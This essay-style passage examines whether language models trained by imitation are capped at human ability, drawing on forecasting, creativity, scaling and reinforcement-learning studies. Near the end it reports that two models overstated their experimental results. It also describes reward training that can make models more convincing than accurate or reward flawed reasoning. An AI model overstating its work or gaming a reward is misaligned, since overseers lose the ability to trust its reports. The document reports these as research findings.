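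Luo and colleagues did not compare the models with experts' pooled answers. If each expert were right 63.4% of the time, independently of the others, a majority vote of nine would be right 80% of the time and a vote of eleven 82%, so a small committee could have matched the models. Real experts probably share some misconceptions, so the committee would need to be larger.

What the test measures is less clear. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) describes models that learned from text written backwards and still did very well on the test. It concludes that language models are general pattern learners, whether or not the text has the structure of human language. Models may also have recognised traces of the editing, such as a slightly unnatural phrase, instead of predicting the result. But Luo and colleagues found that the models did much worse when they saw the altered sentences without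 the background and methods. They also found no sign that the models had memorised the abstracts.

If the models were really predicting, the published literature contained enough information to get at least 81% of these results right. Researchers had not drawn many of those inferences, or at least could not draw them on demand in an online test.

### Forecasting against crowds

Forecasting is one of the few areas where researchers routinely compare models with pooled human answers. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives 70% to an event that happens scores 0.09, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

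*ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a continually updated test on real events. Its human baselines were the median forecasts of the general public and of superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events:

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 0.096 |
| Public's median | 0.121 |
| Best model, given a human crowd's forecast | 0.122 |
| Best model without it | 0.136 |

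*Foresight Arena* (2026), which collects published forecasting scores, separates the last two rows. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, matched the public only when it could see a human crowd's predictions.

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* objected that these comparisons are unfair because one model has to beat the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than any particular member. The objection holds for the question of whether a model can beat the best person. But the crowd is the right comparison for testing the pooled-knowledge ceiling, although a median cancels errors without combining what different people know.

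GPT-4.5 did better. The Forecasting Research Institute later scored it at 0.101, the best of any model in its sample, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). The public's median had fallen from second on the leaderboard to 22nd in a year. So imitation with some tuning was enough to beat a crowd of ordinary people but not a crowd of very good forecasters. Since the training text includes the work of excellent forecasters, this result does not disprove the pooled-knowledge ceiling.

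Combining models had given a more favourable result in 2024. *Foresight Arena* reports that Schoenegger and colleagues found the pooled forecasts of 12 models indistinguishable from a human crowd's. But they used only 31 questions, too few to detect a modest difference.

Newer systems have come closer to the superforecasters, but they are no longer simple imitators. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system with its own search pipeline that matched superforecasters on ForecastBench but trailed the market consensus on a harder test. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in July 2026 that several systems had caught up, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment, a company that works with superforecasters, replied in *Not So Fast* that the human scores all came from one exercise in 2024, while the AI systems had kept improving.

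Market prices are a stronger human benchmark, because traders have a financial reason to correct one another's errors. On some ForecastBench questions, every forecaster sees the current price of a prediction market before answering. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that nearly all the forecasters with enough data, 442 of them, would have done better by copying the price. None beat it after a correction for the number of comparisons. Even in August 2026, AI systems had not clearly surpassed people's pooled knowledge, at least on these questions.

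### Creativity

Creativity tests have no answer key, so researchers score them with human judges or by how unrelated the words in an answer are. Koivisto and Grassini (2023), in *Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task*, asked 256 people and three chatbots, including GPT-4, for unusual uses of a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. Six judges rated the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing that some came from chatbots. The chatbots averaged 2.91 and the people 2.47. If human scores follow a bell curve, the average chatbot session scored higher than about 82% of the people.

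Koivisto and Grassini compared the highest human and chatbot scores for each of the four objects, using both the judges' ratings and a computer's measure of originality. People had the highest score in six of these eight comparisons, but this is weak evidence for the title's claim about the best humans, because there were 256 people and only 33 chatbot sessions. If both groups had been equally creative, a person would have come top about 89% of the time. Averaged over all four objects, the best chatbot session had a rating of 3.69 and the best person 3.56, while the best person scored slightly higher on the computer measure.

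People also had only 30 seconds per object, a limit that doesn't handicap a chatbot. In a 2025 replication, *Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI*, the chatbots' lead on best answers disappeared when people had more time and different instructions.

In another common test, participants list ten words that are as unrelated as possible, and a program scores the distances between them. *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models* (Chen and Ding, 2023) found that GPT-4 beat 96% of people when it always chose the most likely next word. *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 100,000 people. GPT-4 scored above the human average, but its mean was only at the 72nd percentile, even at the highest temperature tested. No model in the study, including releases up to June 2025, reached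 the average of the more creative half of people. On a bell curve that average is at about the 79th percentile, so the models were well short of the best people.

Studies with other samples conflict on whether models are more creative than the average person. Hubert, Awa and Zabelina (2024) found in *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative* that GPT-4 was more original than a sample of 151 people on three tests. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *A preliminary, large-scale evaluation of the collaborative potential* that models were no more creative on average than diverse groups of people, and that the people had more of the highest scores.

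One weakness of the word test is that it scores each list separately. A person who gave nearly the same list every time would soon stop seeming creative, but their score wouldn't fall. GPT-4 put "microscope" in 70% of its lists, whereas the most common word in human lists, "car", appeared in 1.4% of them. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) argues that the test mainly captures novelty, and compares the models with an uncreative program that picks random words from a dictionary.

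*Pron vs Prompt* (Marco, Gonzalo and colleagues, 2024) tested the creativity of GPT-4 Turbo against that of Patricio Pron, a prize-winning Argentine novelist. Each proposed 30 titles for imaginary films, and both then wrote synopses of about 600 words for all 60. GPT-4 wrote one set in Spanish and another in English. Six critics and literary scholars scored the texts from 0 to 3.

Pron scored higher than GPT-4 on every quality the critics rated. His average for creativity was 1.94, about twice GPT-4's. For originality of style, he scored 1.70, compared with 0.63 for GPT-4 in English and 0.36 in Spanish. GPT-4 received the top mark for creativity 11 times, but no two critics gave it to the same text.

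This is the clearest GPT-4-era case of a model falling far short of a top writer, but it doesn't establish a ceiling. GPT-4 had one basic prompt and one attempt per title, and its scores for originality of style rose by 57% when it wrote for Pron's titles instead of its own. Pron wrote about as well with GPT-4's titles as with his own. As in the earlier experiments with context, part of the model's weakness came from the text it was given to continue. The critics also became better at recognising GPT-4's style as they read more of it, which may have affected their scores.

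There is also a little evidence about groups. On one set of creative tasks, the best models of the period, Claude and GPT-4, ranked at the 52nd percentile among individuals. Ten answers from one model were together about as creative as the answers of eight to ten people. This shows a model can match a small group, but millions of people wrote its training text.

### The slowdown after GPT-4

If imitation has a ceiling, progress should slow as models approach it. Many people thought this happened with GPT-4.5. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord said that OpenAI had reportedly used ten times as much computation as for GPT-4 and been disappointed by the results. GPT-4.5 was worse than expected at quite a few things, OpenAI announced it with little fanfare, and similar reports came from other companies. Ord concluded that progress had probably slowed, but said that this was hard to measure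 and that not everyone agreed.

A slowdown by itself doesn't reveal its cause. The four ceilings and three more ordinary explanations predict different things:

| Explanation | What ten times the computation should do |
|---|---|
| Average-writer ceiling | Help only on tasks where the model is still below the typical writer |
| Best-writer ceiling | Help until the model matches the best person at each task |
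| Pooled-knowledge ceiling | Help beyond the best person, up to the level of the group |
| Inferable-from-text ceiling | Help until the text has nothing more to teach, at no particular human level |
| Scarce data | Help less on most tasks, until developers find more good text |
| Rising cost | Give a small, regular gain at ten times the price |
| Poor measurement | Give no visible gain on easy tests but a clear one on harder tests |

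If human ability set a ceiling, model performance would level off at different scores on different tasks, each matching the human level for that task. GPT-4's results were very uneven, which gave ample opportunity to look for this pattern. A ceiling set by the best writers cannot explain a stall in programming, where GPT-4 was below the 5th percentile, or in fiction, where it got about half of Pron's marks. A ceiling set by the average writer might explain a stall in fiction but not continued improvement in biology. Public reports about GPT-4.5 mostly gave overall impressions, which can't show whether performance levelled off at the human level for each task.

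Forecasting is an exception. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports a score of 0.117 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4.5 scored better, at 0.101, though the two figures come from different updates of the leaderboard. GPT-4.5 beat the public's median but not the superforecasters'. There is no sign that models stop at the level of the average writer on this task, and the result is consistent with any of the higher ceilings.

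The expected gain was also smaller than many people assumed. Ord says that each halving of a model's remaining error has taken about a million times as much computation. If the error falls as a fixed power of computation, that power is about −0.05, since (10⁶)^−0.05 ≈ 1/2, and ten times the computation lowers the error by only about 11%. Ord also treats each full step between GPT generations as a factor of about 100 in computation. GPT-4.5, at a factor of about ten, was half a step on a logarithmic scale, so people who compared it with the full step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 expected too much.

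A shortage of text would reduce the gain further. The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted can be used to estimate by how much, starting from their model Chinchilla. Computation grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a tenfold increase is usually split by raising both about 3.2 times. This lowers the loss by 0.072 nats. If there is no new text and all the extra computation goes into a larger network, the loss falls by 0.045 nats. The next tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.051 nats with new text and 0.021 without it. The gains shrink much faster without new text, even though the formula has no term for human skill.

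Earlier results showed no sign that improvement slowed at human level. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's internal code from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computation. Models had also been better than people at predicting the next token since GPT-3, so a human limit on prediction did not cause their later slowdown.

Creativity scores seem to rise with model size, but by smaller and smaller amounts. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern when it gave the ten-word test to 35 models with between 14 million and 2.4 trillion parameters, and again with a writing task. The fitted curve peaks at about 100 billion parameters and then falls. This is weak evidence of a real decline, because a curve of that type must turn down somewhere and the sizes of the closed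 models are estimates.

Zhuo and colleagues suggest three explanations: good human text may be running out, many of the largest models use only part of the network at a time, and tuning may restrict what models write. Another possible explanation is that the score is capped by how far apart ten English words can be. Many of the 35 models came out after the GPT-4 era and had further kinds of training, so the study is not a clean test of imitation.

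### Ruthenis's argument for a plateau

Shortly before GPT-4.5 came out, Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI online, argued that pretraining had already reached a plateau at about GPT-4's level. Developers had learned to match the original GPT-4 with far smaller models of around 70 billion parameters. If better methods make a model as good as one ten times its size, then a model as large as GPT-4, trained with those methods, should perform like a much larger one, in effect GPT-5. Ruthenis thought that the large models of late 2024 were only modestly better than GPT-4, a far smaller step than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and therefore expected the next step to be smaller still.

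Ruthenis considered the possibility that the small models had learned from the output of larger ones. If so, their methods could bring a model up to the frontier but not advance it. Better methods would then not have advanced the frontier at all, and the only known way to advance it would be larger pretraining, which reportedly wasn't working well either. Ruthenis made an exception for the new reasoning models in areas where a computer can check the answer.

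A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to offer further support. It was reportedly on a par with GPT-4 but cost $5.5 million to train, compared with about $100 million for GPT-4. Ruthenis asked why such different methods and budgets would produce similar results unless pretraining could not take models past GPT-4's level.

Others in the discussion had good answers. One was that DeepSeek's result is a selection effect, since few people noticed its earlier, weaker models. Another was that a model's size is a poor measure of what went into it. Developers had trained the smaller models on much more text per parameter, which makes them cheaper to run but doesn't show that a large model trained the same way would be ten times better. One commenter estimated that the best models then available had only about nine times GPT-4's effective computation, after allowing for better methods. GPT-4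 had used about 67 times as much as GPT-3. On a logarithmic scale, nine is about half of 67, so an improvement half as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would have been normal.

A third reply was that larger models may have new abilities that a chatbot doesn't bring out. If so, progress would look slow until developers learned how to use those abilities, for example by letting the model operate a computer.

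Ruthenis's argument does not by itself imply a human ceiling, because GPT-4's level is not the level of any particular person or group. One commenter connected the two by suggesting that models that imitate human language can only reproduce human verbal intelligence, and Ruthenis largely agreed. But that suggestion does not specify whose intelligence they would reproduce. GPT-4 was better than nearly all the biology students and worse than nearly all the programmers, so a plateau at its level in every field would not match the average writer, the best writer or the group.

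GPT-4.5's results are therefore consistent with a ceiling, but also with scarce data, rising cost or poor measurement. Developers could get better evidence by training purely imitative models of different sizes on the same text and plotting their scores on each task alongside those of typical people, the best people and groups. If the curves flattened, developers could add more text by writers of the same ability. If the curves then rose, data had been the problem, but if they stayed flat at the human scores, that would be evidence for a ceiling.

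The grid below gives the position of the models relative to each limit. An empty cell means that the study had no suitable comparison.

| Study | Average-writer | Best-writer | Pooled-knowledge | Inferable-from-text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam, Martínez | About level with people who passed | | | |
| Other exams, OpenAI | Above typical candidates on most, far below on some | | | |
| Neuroscience results, Luo and colleagues | Above | Above the average of self-rated top experts | | Limit is at least 81% on this test |
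| Forecasting, *ForecastBench*, 2024 | | | Below superforecasters, level with the public | |
| Forecasting, GPT-4.5 | | | Below superforecasters, above the public | |
| Unusual uses, Koivisto and Grassini | Above | Mixed | | |
| Ten unrelated words, Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues | GPT-4 above | Below | | |
| Creative tasks against groups | About level | | Ten answers match 8–10 people | |
| Film synopses, Marco and colleagues | | Far below | | |

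## Does reinforcement learning refute the ceiling or only go round it?

Reinforcement learning refutes the broad claim that language models cannot exceed the people they learned from, at least in mathematics. It only bypasses the narrower claim about pretraining, because a system that also learns from results does more than imitate. But the two claims are hard to separate. If reinforcement learning mainly brings out abilities that the base model already had, then models can learn more by imitation than many sceptics allow.

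### Rewarding results instead of copying answers

Pretraining raises the probability of whatever a person wrote next, while reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) raises the probability of answers that a checker accepts as correct. The checker is a program that might compare a number with the known solution or run the model's code on a set of tests.

In a widely used version, the model makes several attempts at the same problem, each with its own written reasoning. The checker gives every success a reward of 1 and every failure a reward of 0. The training procedure then works out an "advantage" for each attempt i:

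Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ,

where Rᵢ is the attempt's reward, μ is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation. Attempts with a positive advantage become likelier and the rest become less likely. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If only one succeeds, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 fail, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing.

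The known solution may come from a person, but the model doesn't copy how that person reached it. It also stops mattering how popular an answer is. In the earlier voting example, 40% of writers gave the right answer and 60% shared one mistake, so lowering the temperature made the model worse. A checker rejects that mistake every time, and training moves probability away from it until the model nearly always gives the right answer. This would work even if only 5% of the writers were right, as long as the model sometimes produced the right answer in its attempts.

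### A Go player that learned from results

The best-known demonstration, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, is older than chatbots built on large language models. It learned Go by playing against itself, starting from random moves (DeepMind, 2017). Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how it improved. From the board position, a network gives each move a probability and estimates who will win. Before each move, a search runs 1,600 simulations guided by the network, and usually finds better moves than the network's first choice. The network is then trained to match the search's move probabilities and to predict the eventual winner. As the network improves, so does the search, which gives the network better move probabilities to learn from.

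The part of AlphaGo Zero's loss that concerns moves is a cross-entropy, as in pretraining, so AlphaGo Zero is also a kind of imitator. But it imitates a stronger version of itself, which keeps improving, unlike a collection of human games.

For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design to predict moves in amateur games. They tested both networks on games between professionals:

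| | Trained on human games | Self-taught |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted the professional's move | 54.3% | 49.0% |
| Squared error in predicting the winner (lower is better) | 0.207 | 0.177 |

The self-taught network was worse than the human-trained one at predicting professionals' moves but better at predicting who would win. Within 24 hours of training, it also played better. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players.

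A program can learn from human games and still surpass top human players. AlphaGo Master used human data together with the newer training method, and beat top professionals 60–0 online. After 40 days of training, a larger version of AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Search also contributed a great deal. Without it, this version's rating fell from 5,185 to 3,055, slightly below the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015.

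Somebody wins every game of Go, an advantage most tasks lack. Two equal players each win about half the time, so even random play produces successes to learn from. A network that produced random text would practically never write a valid proof, so language models need pretraining to get their first successes. This makes it hard to tell how much the later training adds.

### Does the training add ability?

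*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. It used pass@k, the share of problems a model gets right in at least one of k attempts. It compared open models of up to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and visual problems.

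The trained models solved more problems than their base models when each had one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the one-attempt score from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the score with 256 attempts.

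A made-up example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems on any attempt. With one attempt at each, it solves half a problem on average, but with 128 attempts at each it almost always solves all ten. After training, it solves eight every time and never solves the other two. The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, even though it can solve fewer problems.

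Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes good solutions easier to draw from the model, without creating new ones. The base model gave high probability to solutions written by the trained model, although they checked this on only two problems. In their experiments, training a small model to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger one did extend the range of problems it could solve.

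The objection to pass@k is that a model with many attempts can guess the right answer. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Wen, Liu and colleagues therefore counted an attempt as a success only if its reasoning was also sound (*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, 2025). By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model up to 1,024 attempts on the 2024 and 2025 competitions. The 2025 result is especially useful because those problems came out after the base model's training cut-off.

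Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read some of the reasoning themselves. For difficult AIME problems that the base model solved, they found at least one sound solution in five of the six clear cases. This is a very small sample, but Wen and colleagues relied mostly on another language model to judge the reasoning, and that model can also make mistakes. They found no gain on Minerva, perhaps because it contains many physics problems and the model they tested had trained only on mathematics with whole-number answers.

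*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest example of added ability. The researchers turned a 2010 computer game about sorting robots into programming puzzles with a new syntax, which could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. A model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each, or 12,800 attempts in total, so its average chance of success per attempt was probably below 1 in 4,000.

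Ordinary training failed too, since there were no successes to reinforce. Sun and colleagues overcame this by first giving partial credit for each test case a program passed, and then rewarding only complete solutions. The model solved less than 1% of the puzzles for about 450 more steps, and then its success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%. The trained models in this study could handle harder versions of familiar problems and new combinations, but did poorly when a problem needed an unconventional solution.

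Later studies support both sides. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school-level problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model could solve all 29 within 64 attempts, though longer training added a modest gain in reasoning. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes what the model outputs but leaves its internal representation of arithmetic errors largely unchanged. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were inactive early in training and active by the end. New features are suggestive, but they don't by themselves show that a model can solve a new kind of problem.

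The February 2026 review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* calls the question unresolved. The results best fit Sun and colleagues' view that the same kind of training can sharpen old skills or produce new ones, depending on the rewards, the mix of training data, problem difficulty and the training recipe.

The distinction also blurs in long pieces of reasoning. Suppose a proof takes 200 steps and a base model gets each step right 90% of the time. It will complete the proof about once in 1.4 billion attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 99%, it will complete the proof 13% of the time. The base model could already do every step, but in practice it would almost never have produced the whole proof.

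This matters for the ceiling because a base model has been trained only to imitate, so it learned whatever it can do within a realistic number of attempts from imitation. If systems trained further with reinforcement learning exceed human level, it is hard to maintain both that reinforcement learning merely brings out existing ability and that imitation stops at human level. The experiments above don't show systems exceeding human level, since many people can solve school and competition problems.

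### The price of learning from results

Ord compared using more computation for a reasoning model's reinforcement learning with using more to let the finished model think for longer. In OpenAI's charts for AIME, 100 times as much thinking raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%. At the rate the charts show for training, the same gain would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

One reason may be that the model learns little from each attempt. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Ord estimates that pretraining supplies about 3 bits of information per token in its later stages. A verdict of right or wrong supplies at most 1 bit, and may come only after 10,000 tokens of reasoning.

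The early gains from reinforcement learning were cheap because developers had spent so little on it. Once it costs as much as pretraining, spending ten times as much on it multiplies the total training cost by 5.5. In October 2025 Ord expected perhaps one more jump beyond GPT-5 before the cheap gains ran out. The paper version, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, allowed for one or two.

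Progress since then has been faster than this suggests. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the length of tasks models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models could by then complete tasks that take skilled humans up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025.

This doesn't refute Ord's ratio, which describes spending more on a given method. Developers can also improve the method and, as Ord expected, have models think for longer. Ord worried that longer thinking would be too expensive, but *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a hundred times as much thinking would cost no more than the original amount after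 about 22 months. Ord's forecast of a slowdown therefore looks wrong, though the ratio may well be right.

### The proofs of 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time, a question that had been open for roughly 90 years. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI described that work in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. In November, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum computers, as Scott Aaronson reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!*

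| Result | Model | Search | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | Internal OpenAI model | About 10,000 agents for 88 hours | Version in Lean |
| Local smoothing | OpenAI's models | Proof found on October 18 | Version in Lean the next day |
| Aaronson–Ambainis | Non-public Anthropic model in a research system | Proof found on the third day of a run | Lean certificate, then human experts |

Lean is a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The figures for agents and hours come from TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). They amount to 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work by one agent. OpenAI has used reinforcement learning in its reasoning models since o1, so further training very probably also contributed.

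The average-writer and best-writer ceilings fail for these whole systems, because no individual had proved the theorems. The pooled-knowledge ceiling also fails if pooling means only that the writers share and discuss what they know, because mathematicians had been free to do that for decades without proving them.

The Navier–Stokes case is harder to interpret than the others. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, people already had the main idea, and the proof is weaker evidence against the pooled-knowledge ceiling.

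None of these proofs exceeds the inferable-from-text ceiling, because an ideal reasoner could have derived the theorems from published axioms and definitions. Lean adds no facts about the world either, since it checks proofs by fixed rules. In mathematics, then, training and search let a system derive more from the text without going beyond what the text implies.

The proofs also don't show what pretraining could do alone. Developers could test this by putting the base model into the same system, with the same number of agents and the same checker. If it found the proofs too, imitation plus search would have been enough. If it failed even with far more attempts, much of the success would be due to the further training.

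### Work without a ready check

Results are weaker where checking is slow or subjective. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results.

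This task has a measurable result, but each measurement requires an expensive experiment, so a model can't try thousands of ideas as it can with short programming problems. The comparison is also demanding, because Epoch AI chose a method that had already succeeded, and most human researchers would probably fail to reinvent it on request.

Models do better when someone else has chosen the question. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model used experimental computation 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts on each task.

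*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Performance on both could still be improving, and METR reports improvement on tasks that are hard to score. Ord explains such a gap by saying that reinforcement learning produces depth without breadth. DeepMind's early game-playing systems became superhuman at single Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another.

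### Limits set by raters and checkers

If imitation no longer limits the model, the source of the reward may limit it instead. When the reward comes from human ratings, a model can improve only as far as people can tell better answers from worse ones. This limit is often higher than what the raters could produce themselves. But if raters prefer a convincing false proof to a clumsy correct one, training will make the model more convincing and less accurate.

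Go shows how human ratings could hold a system back. AlphaGo Zero came to prefer corner sequences that professionals had not known. A rater who judged moves by professional habit might have marked those sequences down and favoured the network trained on human games, but the final score had no such bias.

Checkers avoid this problem, but people have to be able to write them. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes RLVR as confined to tasks such as mathematics and competitive programming. The paper uses demonstrations for other tasks, which makes training depend on human examples again. But people can write a checker without being able to solve the problem. In the earlier example of the primes, multiplying two factors to check them is much quicker than finding them.

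A checker also rewards only what it measures. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on final answers, it eventually got almost all the easier training questions right, but a substantial share of those answers came from flawed reasoning. Lean avoids this problem for proofs by checking each step, though it doesn't assess whether a theorem is worth proving.

*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites theoretical work showing that reinforcement learning in many cases needs a base model that already produces good answers reasonably often. Sun and colleagues used 768 attempts per training step. At that rate, a model that succeeds once in a million attempts would take about 1,300 steps to produce its first success, unless someone found a way to give partial credit.

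Outside mathematics and programming, an answer may have to be tested in the world. Swanson's idea that fish oil helps people with Raynaud's syndrome, for example, needs a clinical trial, which takes months and can't be repeated thousands of times. But a trial supplies facts that no text contained, so a system that learned from enough trials could also exceed the ceiling set by what can be inferred from text.
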